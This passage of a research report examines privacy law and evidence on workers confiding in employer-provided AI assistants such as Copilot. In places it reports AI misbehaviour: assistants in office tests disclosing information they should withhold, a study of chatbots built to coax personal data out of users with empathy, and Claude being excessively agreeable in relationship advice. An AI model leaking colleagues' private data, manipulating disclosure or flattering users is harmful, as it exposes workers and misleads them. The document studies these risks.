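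SLM Rijk also began a broader assessment of fundamental rights, but stopped because the method did not suit a general-purpose assistant. That is unfortunate for workers, because the harms that concern them most, such as pressure to use the assistant or unfair treatment based on its inferences, go beyond data protection.

Microsoft then made or announced changes. Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out the assessment, lowered its findings to two medium and nine low risks in *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). The medium risks were that Copilot's replies might contain inaccurate or incomplete personal data, and that Microsoft kept pseudonymised metadata about Copilot use for 18 months. The low ratings depended on each school or university taking the recommended precautions. Privacy Company's client, an IT cooperative for Dutch education, advised restraint.

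Microsoft's own account of a further review in May 2026 is more positive. In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser writes that Copilot can comply with the GDPR, but also that both medium risks remain and the advice has not changed.

He mentions a "Workplace Harm" filter, which Microsoft introduced after talks with works councils. It is meant to stop Copilot from using workplace communications to evaluate employees or draw conclusions about them. If it works, Dana could not simply ask Copilot whether Karin seems committed to her job. However, filters can also make answers incomplete, and Privacy Company kept one risk at medium partly because Microsoft offers no option to adjust or disable its filters.

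The Dutch assessments led to improvements because their clients buy software for a whole government and a whole education sector. Karin has no such bargaining power, and her company probably has little. SLM Rijk also warned that Copilot relies on existing permissions, so each organisation must put its own access rights in order. IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note for Dutch municipalities, claims that Copilot can reach poorly restricted SharePoint documents even if the user lacks access. This conflicts with SLM Rijk's description, but the note most likely means documents that users can open but were never supposed to.

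### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the British regulator takes much the same view of consent as the Working Party, that it is rarely appropriate because workers may feel they have no choice. The regulator says employers should have a clear purpose, use the least intrusive means and tell workers what they collect. They should also normally consult workers or their representatives when assessing high-risk monitoring. British workers have no general equivalent of the German council's right to block a system.

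American federal law gives employers much more freedom. The Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting electronic messages, but it makes exceptions for companies that provide the communication service, within limits, and for cases where one party has consented. A related law on stored messages exempts the provider of the service. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court applied that exemption to an insurer that had searched an agent's email on its own server. The court also found that the insurer had not intercepted the emails, because they were already in storage.

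Many companies now rent their mail system from Microsoft or Google, which makes the provider exception less straightforward to apply, but they can usually rely on consent instead. A typical policy says that the company may monitor its systems, and American courts often treat a worker who reads the policy and keeps using those systems as having consented. That would not count as valid consent under Opinion 2/2017, because refusing would mean giving up the email account she needs for her job.

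Some states require employers to tell workers about monitoring. Since May 2022, New York has required employers to give new hires written notice, which the worker must acknowledge. Fines can reach $500 for a first violation and $3,000 for a third. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. Under these laws, a worker would learn that her employer could read her email, but she would gain no right to refuse.

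California's protections go furthest. Since January 2023, its consumer privacy law has fully covered the employees of larger businesses. They can ask what data their employer holds about them and, with exceptions, have it corrected or deleted. The law treats the contents of emails as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient. From January 2027, businesses that let software replace human judgement in decisions such as promotion or dismissal must notify the people affected and, in some cases, let them opt out. An assistant's ordinary advice to Karin would not count as such a decision.

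### Other people's words

Even if Karin freely agreed to everything, her consent under the GDPR would cover only data that relates to her. It would not cover Tom's messages about Dana or the medical reports that customers send Karin. The company needs a separate legal ground for using other people's data, usually legitimate interests again. The balance of interests is less favourable to the company here, because Tom receives none of the advice.

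Under US federal law, one party's consent is enough to intercept a message, so a worker can agree to have messages from a colleague intercepted. California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so an assistant that transcribes a confidential meeting there may need the consent of every participant.

Employers and vendors can point to existing permissions. Tom chose to send the messages to Karin, who could already search them, reread them or show them to someone else. Executives have long let human secretaries read their mail without asking the people who write to them. If the assistant finds only what Karin could find herself and shows it only to her, Tom loses little privacy.

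That reply works for a single answer to Karin, but it assumes that the assistant will recognise what it should not repeat. A secretary who reads Tom's complaint would know not to mention it to Dana, but the assistants in the office tests by Fu and colleagues often disclosed information they should have withheld. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Microsoft Copilot for M365 and privacy* gives the example of managers who ask Copilot to draft an invitation to a company event. Because the managers have very broad access rights, the draft might open with an anecdote about an employee's pregnancy.

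Another reply is that people should expect less privacy at work, since Tom knows that he is using the company's chat system and that the company may keep records. The GDPR's explanatory text makes people's reasonable expectations part of the legitimate-interests test, and the Working Party set out to balance them against employers' interests, according to SCL's *Data Processing at Work* (2017). But Tom may have sent his messages before the company had an assistant. Once assistants are common, he will have more reason to expect one to read what he writes, so their spread alone will weaken the protection the test gives him. *Bărbulescu* limits this effect, since an employer cannot remove all private life from the workplace by announcing new rules.

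Opinion 2/2017 suggests that employees should be able to set aside private spaces in their work software, and that neither the employer nor colleagues should look at the contents of calendar entries that an employee marks as private. This would help Karin keep her Thursday appointment private. Tom could mark his own appointments as private too, but not a message already in Karin's account.

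## What makes workers confide in an assistant, or hold back?

Questions about productivity often lead to personal matters, because the reason for unfinished work may lie outside work. In these invented examples, a worker asks an ordinary question and then explains the reason for it. Karin's treatment leaves her exhausted on Fridays, and her assistant received this information only because she told it.

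| Worry | What the worker asks | What she adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | "Why am I so slow after lunch?" | She has slept four hours a night since January |
| Illness | "How do I catch up on Fridays?" | She has treatment on Thursdays |
| Caring duties | "How do I stop working in the evenings?" | She leaves at three to look after her father |
| Conflict with a manager | "How should I handle late requests?" | She thinks her manager wants her to fail |
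| Fear of dismissal | "Which task should I do first?" | She has heard about job cuts and wants to look indispensable |

If a worker asks a question without explaining the situation behind it, an assistant would probably suggest a walk or a to-do list. The explanation makes better advice possible, but few workers would want their manager to read it.

### How often do people confide?

Nobody has published a count of how often workers confide in an assistant their employer provides. The nearest figures come from a Microsoft paper, *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to classify what people do with Copilot's chat. It estimates that about 10% of use is personal. Of 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026, just over 2% were informal exchange or entertainment.

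Neither figure measures how often workers confide in an assistant. The personal share could be mostly recipes and holiday plans. The other categories describe tasks, such as refining text, so if Karin asked Copilot to polish an email requesting reduced hours, her prompt would probably count as editing. The sample also left out data that Microsoft keeps within the EU, so it largely misses workers with some of the strongest legal protection.

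Researchers know more about personal accounts. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), people sought guidance on a personal decision in roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness and 26% careers, so about one conversation in 65 overall asked for career guidance. Anthropic's earlier *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations as emotional or personal exchanges. People discussed job searches and stress at work, and some very long conversations dealt with workplace conflicts. The difference between 2.9% and 6% doesn't show growth, because Anthropic defined the categories differently.

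People may also keep personal questions for their own devices and time. GeekWire (2025) describes a Microsoft study of 37.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Copilot. Health was the leading topic on phones at all hours, while work and technical questions dominated on computers during business hours. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use of Claude rises at weekends and that requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. Neither study followed the same people across work and private accounts.

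The best figure on caring duties comes from outside the workplace. In a survey for *Beyond Judgment* (2026), 25 of 107 mothers (23.4%) said they had asked a chatbot for reassurance when they felt guilty about taking breaks or spending too little time with their child. None of these studies measures how often people mention a fear of dismissal.

Counts by topic also miss what people mention in passing. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots and mental health, shared diagnoses, relationship conflicts and financial details, often while using the chatbot for something else.

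### Is it easier to tell a machine?

One participant in that study said that not being judged by the chatbot "definitely reduces a barrier for me being candid". But candid chats also leave a record, and another participant realised that anyone who logged into their chatbots could read all their deepest fears.

Experiments give some support to the idea that people confide more in machines than in other people. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on conversational interfaces, describes an experiment in which people disclosed shame more readily to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) links deep disclosure to the perceptions that the AI isn't human and that it follows the user's train of thought. But the paper acknowledges that confiding a lot may have led people to rate the AI's understanding more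 highly.

The clearest contrary result comes from *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026), in which 373 people imagined the same mental health consultation in one of three forms. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor over text chat and 3.85 with a chatbot.

The difference between the in-person doctor and the chatbot is solid, but the difference between the texting doctor and the chatbot could be chance (p = 0.15). Many people who texted with the doctor also suspected a machine. That group's average agreement that they had chatted with one was 5.12 out of 7, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group. The experiment therefore can't show whether the machine or the text chat put people off. In the experiment, the alternative to the chatbot was also a doctor with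 a duty of confidentiality, whereas Karin's alternative might be Dana.

### Two listeners in one chat

Whether people confide in an assistant may depend on whom they imagine they are telling. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Six felt freer telling an assistant about their disability than telling people, or found it took less effort. They thought of the assistant as a helper that needed the facts and would not judge them. One participant would rather tell an AI about their blindness than tell a ride-hailing driver, because drivers had cancelled rides after learning of it.

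Three others thought mainly of the company that stores the data, and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, which Taheri and colleagues cite, 60% of respondents preferred an AI to a human for reading sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents preferred the AI if a technology company would receive the images.

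One participant's situation resembled that of a worker using an employer's account. They had described their disability in an assistant's settings, then applied for an internship at the company that made it. After a quick rejection, they wondered whether the company had looked at their chats. Nothing suggests that it had, but the participant had no way to check.

Many participants limited what they disclosed by describing a need instead of a diagnosis. One told ChatGPT about their wheelchair but not their condition, which they had also kept from their employer of five and a half years. Karin could similarly say that she can't take new files on Fridays and leave out the reason. Naming the condition didn't guarantee better help. One participant who cannot stand named theirs and still got a warning not to stand up too quickly.

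Seven of the 12 participants welcomed the assistant's memory because it saved them from repeating themselves. But stored facts sometimes turned up where they didn't belong. One participant did research for clients, and an assistant recorded them as working at the clients' organisations. Of the eight who discussed a "remember this" button on each message, four didn't want one, and one explained that they couldn't say in advance when a fact would be relevant. All five who discussed a visible record of what the assistant had stored liked the idea.

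The counts come from 12 people. The interviewer, who is disabled herself, sometimes offered her own experiences as examples. Taheri and colleagues think this made participants more open but acknowledge that it may also have steered their answers. Participants mostly described assistants they had chosen themselves, so the company behind the assistant was usually a vendor with no say over their jobs.

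### Chatbots that ask staff how they feel

Some employers have offered staff a chatbot just for personal concerns. Hungerbuehler, Daley and colleagues (2021), in *Chatbot-Based Assessment of Employees’ Mental Health*, tried one named Viki with the 120 employees of an industrial plant in São Paulo in late 2019. Viki asked standard questions about anxiety, depression, stress and burnout, and people mostly picked from preset answers. Of the 120 employees, 98 started and 77 (64.2%) finished. Hungerbuehler and colleagues contrast this with a 34% response rate in an earlier online survey at work.

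Management saw only anonymous, pooled results, and the researchers merged departments with fewer than eight people. That probably raised the response rate, but the trial had no comparison group, so the rate could equally reflect the campaign around it. The researchers also asked department managers to promote the check-up, and an invitation through a manager is harder to ignore. Some of the researchers worked for the company that built Viki.

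The results also leave out 43 employees who never finished. Most participants had low scores, but those who dropped out may have had the most to hide. Tawfik and colleagues estimated that, among the physicians they studied, burnout was more common in those who ignored a wellbeing survey.

*Meeting the Behavioral Health Needs of Health Care Workers During COVID-19* describes a chatbot for health workers. Staff worried that their workplace would identify them as having a mental health disorder, so the designers had the chatbot record no names, departments or roles. This protects staff more than pooling their data or promising not to look at it, because those details aren't there to look up. An assistant in an employer account can't easily do the same, since it works by knowing whose mailbox it reads.

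Interviewees in *Workplace Health and Wellbeing in Small and Medium Sized Enterprises (SMEs)* said that employees keep quiet because they fear leaks, particularly in smaller organisations. *Investigating Employees’ Concerns and Wishes Regarding Digital Stress Management Interventions* found that employees worried about privacy in stress-management software, and worried more when researchers introduced a version that adapts to each user.

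### When an evaluator can see

The best experiment on being watched, Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), studied a different kind of exposure. Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories. After each choice, they saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. The AI was right 85% of the time, more often than any worker was without it. An HR specialist then scored each worker, and higher scores improved the chance of a second job at double the pay.

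Almog told a third of the workers that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. This visibility reduced switching from 30.5% of images to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurately each of them would do the same task again, so they gave up some of the accuracy that would earn them the job.

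Half of the watched workers also read that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform. This made no difference, and some said it only raised the expectations they had to meet. Their fear had some basis, because when Almog paid returning workers to predict which of their peers would do well, they marked people down for relying on AI. Three extra switches counted against a worker slightly more than one wrong answer.

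The experiment is only indirect evidence about confiding, because the specialist saw a percentage and nothing about anybody's health or manager. The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. When Almog let them choose a line of praise for their public profile, 25.8% chose "confidence in your own judgment" if the profile would also reveal their use of AI, compared with 11.9% if it wouldn't. At a company such as Accenture, which rewards the use of AI, workers could even want their use to be seen. The freelancers could also avoid the exposure by giving up a little accuracy, while Karin can't get specific advice about her Fridays without mentioning her Thursdays.

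A New Zealand study, *Beyond the hype*, addresses disclosure more directly but doesn't measure how much workers disclosed. Ekandjo interviewed and collected journals from workers in government, technology, education and finance who used Viva Insights. Some valued it as a "safety net" that showed them patterns they would have missed. But they were "always suspicious" because they never quite knew who was reading their data.

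The suspicion affected even the tool's mood tracker, in which people pick a face to match how they feel. Workers said they "do the smiley faces" but worried when they chose a frowning one. Microsoft says that only workers themselves can see their personal figures in Viva Insights, so they may have worried more than they needed to. If some of them picked a smile to be safe, the tool's record would make them look happier than they were.

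Workers may hold back from an assistant that depends on honest answers if their employer could see those answers. *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025), a study of an assistant that helps people think through their meetings, warns that employer monitoring could expose users' doubts, mistakes and opinions of colleagues. Users who censor themselves for this reason, it adds, would get less out of the exercise. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, found that some people using personal accounts also held back, describing their problems vaguely or in the third person to protect their privacy.

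### Does a warm tone draw out too much?

In the coaching trial by Nepal and colleagues, 52.5% of participants said the agent's tone made it easier to talk about their concerns. A good doctor's manner has the same effect, so this is a problem only if people share things they would rather have kept private.

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that either behaved normally or tried to collect personal information in one of several styles. An empathetic style got people to reveal the most, yet participants rated its privacy risk almost as low as that of an ordinary chatbot.

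These chatbots were warm and also kept asking for personal details, so the trial can't show the effect of warmth alone. Work assistants ask for fewer personal details. One of the disabled participants said that people ask about a disability, whereas with AI "you just have to tell it". Assistants could start asking more as they begin to offer help unprompted, and a friendly question about why Karin seems tired would be much closer to what Zhan and colleagues tested.

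Friendliness can also make people hold back. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people doing a task with a robot that didn't look human revealed more about themselves to the version that shared less about itself. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), some people found a chatbot intrusive when it presented itself as familiar and opened with emotional questions. One said they would have shared more if it had started with less personal questions.

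An assistant's agreement may matter as much as its tone. In a 2026 analysis, Anthropic found that Claude was excessively agreeable in 9% of guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. It sometimes agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. A worker who complains about her manager and gets such an answer may well go on to say more, though Anthropic did not measure that. In stress tests, a later model's rate for relationships was half as high, but Anthropic can't say how much of the drop came from training aimed at the problem.

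### Do notices change behaviour?

No published experiment tests whether workers confide less in an assistant after reading that their employer can see their chats. Almog's experiment comes closest, because workers could react only to what he told them the specialist could see. A short, specific notice cut their use of the AI by 14%.

Notices in real products differ from the one in Almog's study, which workers read just before a paid task and which named somebody who would certainly look. In Gemini, Google warns that activity "might still be visible" to administrators. Some workers will ignore a warning like that, and others may develop the vague suspicion that Ekandjo found. Many people also don't know the basic facts that such a notice would explain. One participant interviewed by Taheri and colleagues learned only during the interview that assistants have a memory.

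A notice could also make people more open. Another participant, who told assistants very little, said they might use them more if they could see which of their data would be saved. A reassuring notice, such as one saying that data is automatically deleted after a week, might therefore encourage workers to confide, while one disclosing compliance searches would probably discourage them. The second notice would still help Karin, even if it led to worse advice, because she would know what she was risking.

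An employer could test this by telling half its staff, in a plain sentence above the chat box, who can read their prompts. Software would then have to count the prompts that mention health or a manager, without anyone reading them. Counts and colleagues have shown a way to do that, using a classifier that gave the researchers only pooled percentages.

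## How do workers weigh usefulness against exposure?

In Nepal and colleagues' survey, 54.3% of the employees who wanted a productivity agent were comfortable sharing personal information with it, but that figure doesn't measure how good the advice would have to be for them to share, or how much exposure would put them off. Researchers studying this trade-off mostly start from the privacy calculus, a model in which people disclose information when they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks.

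In its simplest form, Karin compares the benefit $B$ of telling her assistant about her treatment with the probability $p$ that this goes wrong, multiplied by the loss $L$ if it does. She tells the assistant if

$$B > p \times L$$

Suppose better advice about her Fridays is worth 10 points to her, and Dana finding out about the treatment would be a loss of 300. If she puts the chance of that at 5%, the expected loss is 15 and she keeps quiet. At 2%, it is 6 and she tells the assistant. Nobody does these sums explicitly, but the model only assumes that people act roughly as if they did.

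*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) applies the model to data that people share so that a system can be checked for unfairness. It classes payment as a benefit and the way the data is stored as a risk. The type of information, who does the monitoring and what they use the data for can be either. For a work assistant, the type of information is both. Karin's treatment explains the unfinished work, but it is also what she most wants to hide, so she can't get the benefit by sharing only what she doesn't mind sharing.

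### When people worry and share anyway

The main objection to the privacy calculus is that people's stated privacy concerns often don't match their behavior, a mismatch researchers call the privacy paradox. Norberg and colleagues found in 2007 that people who worried strongly about privacy still gave services their personal details, according to *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), a Swiss study of data donation. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) describes the same pattern among chatbot users, who tolerate more leakage in exchange for more usefulness. If the objection is right, the worries staff report in a survey are a very poor guide to whether they will use the assistant.

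Defenders of the model reply that people do weigh benefits and risks, but badly. Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, mention two known errors. People tend to think bad outcomes are less likely for them than for others, which would turn Karin's 5% into 2%. They also give too much weight to immediate benefits. If Karin gets the advice today and counts a loss next year at half its value, her expected loss falls from 15 to 7.5, and she tells the assistant even though she has judged the probability correctly. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* cites a related 2015 idea, the "bounded" privacy calculus, in which people's existing attitudes and limited attention constrain how they assess each situation.

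People may also overlook some risks entirely. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), workshop participants were willing to tell an AI system a lot about themselves to get more personal support. They worried about peers gossiping or judging them, and less about how the system would store their data, what it would infer or who would use it later. A worker who reasons this way might think carefully about what coworkers could learn but overlook the hidden folder that compliance staff can search.

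Another reply is that worry affects what people share more than whether they share. According to the study of chatbot memory, users tend to disclose sensitive details about their health and way of life but hold back direct identifiers. That would be a sensible compromise on a personal account without a real name, but it doesn't help Karin, whose employer account already carries her name.

These replies are plausible, but they make the model hard to test, because a hidden bias or a forgotten risk could explain any choice afterwards. The model is informative only when researchers measure the benefits and risks that people see, then check whether these predict what people do.

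### Worried users at work

Nirschl and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work, a third of them in IT and technology. The study came out in August 2026, but the researchers collected the data when ChatGPT's Enterprise plan had existed for five months and its Team plan for less than one, which points to early 2024. Few participants could have had an employer account, and the researchers didn't ask whether they did.

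Participants' general privacy concern averaged 3.88 out of 5, but 57% used ChatGPT for work several times a week or daily, and 74 people used it to help with email. This resembles the privacy paradox, although the more worried participants did use it slightly less. The standardised coefficient was −0.14 for how often they used it and −0.17 for how many kinds of task they used it for. Participants averaged three kinds of task, with a standard deviation of 1.41, so someone one standard deviation more worried than average would use ChatGPT for about 0.24 fewer kinds of task.

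The link was stronger among the 121 people who said their organisation had no policy on such tools, or who didn't know of one, with coefficients of −0.23 for frequency and −0.26 for kinds of task. Among the 103 people whose organisations had a policy, neither coefficient was significant. Nirschl and colleagues think that workers without guidance act on their own worries, while a policy gives them a framework for using the tool safely. People with a policy also used ChatGPT for more kinds of task.

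The difference between the two groups is less certain than it sounds, because the researchers fitted a separate model to each. An effect that is significant in one group but not in a slightly smaller one may still be similar in size in both. The researchers acknowledge that organisations with policies may also differ in other ways. The survey covered only people who used ChatGPT, so it missed anyone whose worries had kept them from using it, which probably makes worry look less important than it is.

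The policies would not have helped Karin much. The most common ones told staff to remove identifying details from what they entered, or banned personal information outright. These rules protect customers and may well reassure workers who are nervous about breaking confidentiality. But to follow them, Karin would have had to leave out her treatment, so she would have avoided exposure and received only the general advice.

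The survey also used eleven true-or-false statements based on OpenAI's policies to test what people knew about how ChatGPT handles data. The average score was 36%, lower than guessing would produce, partly because "unsure" counted as wrong. Nirschl and colleagues report that 90% wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymise personal information and 84% wrongly believed it guaranteed secure communication channels, though some of these people may have been unsure. Either way, most participants were weighing the benefits against risks they did not understand. People with a policy at work scored slightly higher, but still below 40%.

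### Sharing that never stops

Teebken, Hess and Pretschner (2024) argue in *Navigating the New Norm* that employees share data with workplace AI continuously rather than through separate decisions. They use the term continuous data sharing for an ongoing process in which the data, the employee's part in it and its results keep changing. A ChatGPT user in 2024 could decide what to type each time, but once an employee or her employer decides to use an assistant that reads her email, every email she sends adds to what it can read.

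*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Teebken, Hess and colleagues, 2025) applied the privacy calculus to workplace AI assistants. It found that perceived benefits and perceived risks had equally strong effects on employees' willingness to share data continuously with an assistant and their intention to adopt one. Personalisation, the assistant's value to the organisation and the feeling that it invaded privacy were among the most important factors.

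These employees apparently gave a lot of weight to their employer's gain when deciding whether to share data, whereas in the simple model Karin weighs only her own gain against her own loss. Some may care about their company's success, and others may expect to do better in a company that does well. An employer could appeal to these motives honestly, but it could also use them to get more data than the assistant's help to the worker would justify.

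The work was part of a project at bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation. bidt's *Determinants of Data Disclosure in Digital Workplaces (DetDat)* reports that privacy concern was the strongest source of perceived risk. Trust in the employer and the service provider reduced it, as did a belief that regulation works. The institute concludes that organisations can't make up for poor protection just by offering more benefits.

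That conclusion doesn't follow from equal weights alone. Suppose willingness to share is

$$W = a + b_B B - b_R R$$

where $B$ and $R$ are the benefits and risks that an employee sees. If $b_B = b_R$, one extra unit of benefit cancels exactly one extra unit of risk, so an employer could in principle offset a risk by making the assistant more useful. The institute may mean that companies can't increase the benefits enough in practice, or that benefits stop helping when the risk is high, but the second would need a different formula. The advice to reduce the risk is still good. Buying off a worry leaves the exposure where it was, and an employee who learns later what the company has kept may feel cheated.

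The equal weights are also an average across employees. Someone with a healthy family and a friendly manager may see almost no risk, while Karin has something specific to lose. A company could therefore find that most staff are happy to share and still put a few employees in a bad position.

Workers' views of an assistant's usefulness and their concerns about exposure may not be independent. In *Datafication at work*, Teebken, Constantiou and Tuunainen (2025) plan to test whether employees with more privacy concerns also feel more productive. They cite a 2023 survey in which about 80% of employees said AI had improved their performance, while over half of those whose work involved AI collecting data were worried about privacy. Many people are probably in both groups, since those who use an assistant all day see most clearly both how much it helps and how much information it has about them.

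### An experiment with real secrets

Zhang and colleagues, whose method of giving an agent personal details was described earlier, went further than asking about willingness. They had 450 people in the United States use an agent that spoke for them in a group chat, either at a weekly work meeting or in a discussion of a family trip. The other two members of the chat were also software and mostly followed a script.

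Beforehand, each participant wrote down ordinary facts needed for the task and three things they wouldn't want the others to know. For the work meeting, the three things were a habit or difficulty at work, a plan on a weekday and something from their private life. The researchers' examples included a therapy appointment and money trouble.

Zhang and colleagues then randomly assigned the participants to nine groups of 50. The groups differed in what the agent could access (everything, everything except the private items, or nothing) and in when it asked for approval (before every message, only when a second model detected something sensitive, or never). Afterwards, participants rated their privacy concern, trust and willingness to use such an agent again on seven-point scales.

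The table compares each group's concern with that of people whose agent had full access and asked every time. Its figures are sums of the study's published coefficients, which adjust for age, gender, education and some attitudes.

| The agent could read | Asked every time | Asked when it detected something sensitive | Never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | −0.79 | −0.23 |
| Everything except private items | −1.39 | −1.45 | −1.75 |
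| Nothing personal | −2.07 | −1.04 | −1.44 |

Differences below about 0.7 could easily be chance. With full access, an agent that asked only when it detected something sensitive caused less concern than one that asked every time, and raised trust by 0.49. Zhang and colleagues emphasise this result, which is good news for designers because the agent that caused less concern also interrupted less.

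The way the agent asked affected concern when it could reach private items, but made almost no difference when it could not. When the agent had no personal data, asking selectively was about a point worse than asking every time, perhaps because people lost the chance to check each message and got no protection in return. Removing the private items worked better than asking selectively. When the agent asked every time, removing them lowered concern by 1.39 points, raised trust by 0.88 and increased willingness to use the agent by 1.10. Selective asking produced a smaller gain in willingness, which was not significant.

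Full access brought these participants very little benefit. In the groups with full access, 81% found the agent useful, compared with 89% where it couldn't read the private items and 86% where it could read nothing personal. The agent's task, reporting last week's work to colleagues, didn't require private details such as a therapist's appointment. The experiment therefore shows how people react to exposure when it brings hardly any benefit, but not what they would accept from an assistant whose advice depended on the sensitive fact, as Karin's does.

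Zhang and colleagues made sure that everyone in the full-access groups saw the agent put at least one of their private items into a message, and the average was 2.4. Participants were therefore rating an agent that had just told colleagues something private, or tried to, so the ratings may overstate concern about an assistant that can read everything but doesn't share it.

### Why asking less often can feel like more control

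Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of selective asking to people's sense of control. Among people whose agents had full access, those asked selectively rated their control 0.48 points higher on a five-point scale than those asked every time, even though the second group could change every message. The researchers suggest that constant requests tire people and shift responsibility onto them, while requests made only when something is at stake feel like help.

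The statistics suggest that control explains only part of the drop in concern, so the paper's claim that selective asking works exclusively through control is too strong. The path through control accounts for 0.23 of the 0.79 drop. The direct effect was larger, at 0.65, and only just missed significance. The researchers also measured control and concern in the same questionnaire, so people may have felt less in control because they were worried.

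People can also feel in control without using that control. Of the 150 people whose agent had full access, 37% didn't notice that its messages contained private information, even though they had written that information themselves a few minutes before. Zhang and colleagues report that more people noticed when the agent asked selectively (68%) than when it asked every time (62%). With 50 people in each group, that is 34 people against 31, and the difference could easily be chance.

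The removals point slightly the other way. With selective asking, 28 of the 34 people who noticed a disclosure removed at least one private item, compared with 30 of the 31 who noticed when the agent asked every time. Selective asking made people feel better but did not clearly make them safer. Each group had 50 people, so about two in five in both groups did not catch and remove anything, which is a poor result for a safeguard that relies on users checking drafts.

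Selective asking also depends on the detector's accuracy. In the experiment, it missed 61 of the 377 or so messages that contained something private, about one in six, and raised only three false alarms. People who experienced a missed warning generally trusted the agent less. The main results stayed the same when the researchers excluded everyone affected by an error. But they had already replaced 14 participants during the study, 11 of them because the detector had missed a disclosure and never given them a correct warning. A real product would still serve people like those 11, so its average user would have a somewhat worse experience than the study suggests.

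In the experiment, people with a degree reported 0.69 points more privacy concern than people without one. Similarly, in the survey of ChatGPT users at work, people with basic education were the least concerned. A company that asks only its employees with degrees about an assistant may therefore hear more concern than it would from its whole staff.

### What people will let an agent say

The private items in Zhang and colleagues' experiment belonged to the user, but Karin's assistant also handles what Tom and her customers have told her. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 169 Americans to judge messages from the position of the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about. Three of the six groups read that the sender was writing the message personally, and the other three that the sender's AI agent was writing and sending it.

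Each participant saw ten of 60 scenarios, all of which involved sharing something people would normally consider inappropriate to share. Each scenario had nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identification. In one scenario, somebody tells a mutual friend about a survivor of domestic violence. In the mildest version, "a friend of mine" is settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing version names Emily, the park where she jogs and the centre where she attended a meeting. Participants accepted or rejected each version, which produced 1,650 sets of nine answers.

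People were less willing to accept messages that were more detailed or more identifying, and they became more sensitive to identifying details when an agent sent the message. In a further exploratory analysis, recipients, and senders sharing their own information, were less likely to accept most of the fully identifying versions when an agent sent them. Recipients were more accepting of some detailed messages from an agent about other people, as long as the messages didn't identify anyone.

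People seem willing to let an agent pass on the substance of their information but not their name, which suggests they don't simply want AI to say less. But it is hard to separate the two in an office. If Karin's assistant tells Dana that "someone on the team" has regular treatment on Thursdays, Dana needs only the team calendar to work out who it is. Removing the name protects people best when the recipient doesn't know them.

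The answers also varied a lot from person to person, and people who felt a stronger need for privacy were more cautious about identifying details. One participant, imagining that a friend's agent was sharing their recent trauma, accepted the general versions and rejected the detailed ones. A single rule set by an employer would be too loose for some workers and too strict for others. But nobody in the study sent or received a real message, and people may accept wording in a study that would upset them if it reached a friend.

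### Comfort, intention and behaviour

These studies use the word "share" for quite different things.

| Study | What participants did | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | Said how comfortable they would be sharing data with an agent | Stated comfort |
| Teebken and colleagues | Said how willing they were to share data continuously and adopt an assistant | Intention |
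| Guo and colleagues | Accepted or rejected messages in written scenarios | Judgement of imagined cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gave an agent real secrets and watched it use them in a simulated chat | Reactions, and some behaviour |
| Nirschl and colleagues | Reported how often they used ChatGPT for work and for what | Reported behaviour |

People often share data they say they want to protect (the privacy paradox), so stated comfort, though easy to measure, is the weakest guide to what they will do. Reported behaviour is a better guide, but people forget what they typed or prefer not to admit it. *AI is from the devil* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) also relied on reported behaviour. The study asked 422 people how often they shared ten kinds of personal data with chatbots, including location, religion and criminal records, according to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the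 data to test whether language models can imitate people's privacy choices.

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) uses a more realistic method, though for expertise rather than personal secrets. Knowledge workers reviewed material drawn from their own work and chose what to release for AI systems to reuse. Researchers could do the same with a mailbox by showing workers the ten items an assistant had picked to answer their question and letting them remove any before it replied. They could then compare these choices about real messages, such as an HR thread, with what the same workers had said about privacy a week earlier.

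None of the studies gave an employer access to the data. Zhang and colleagues' participants were on a paid research platform, and their "colleagues" in the chat were fictional. Nirschl and colleagues asked about company policies but not whether anyone at the company could read the chats. The freelancers in Almog's experiment did face an evaluator and changed their behavior, but the evaluator could see only how often they took the AI's advice.

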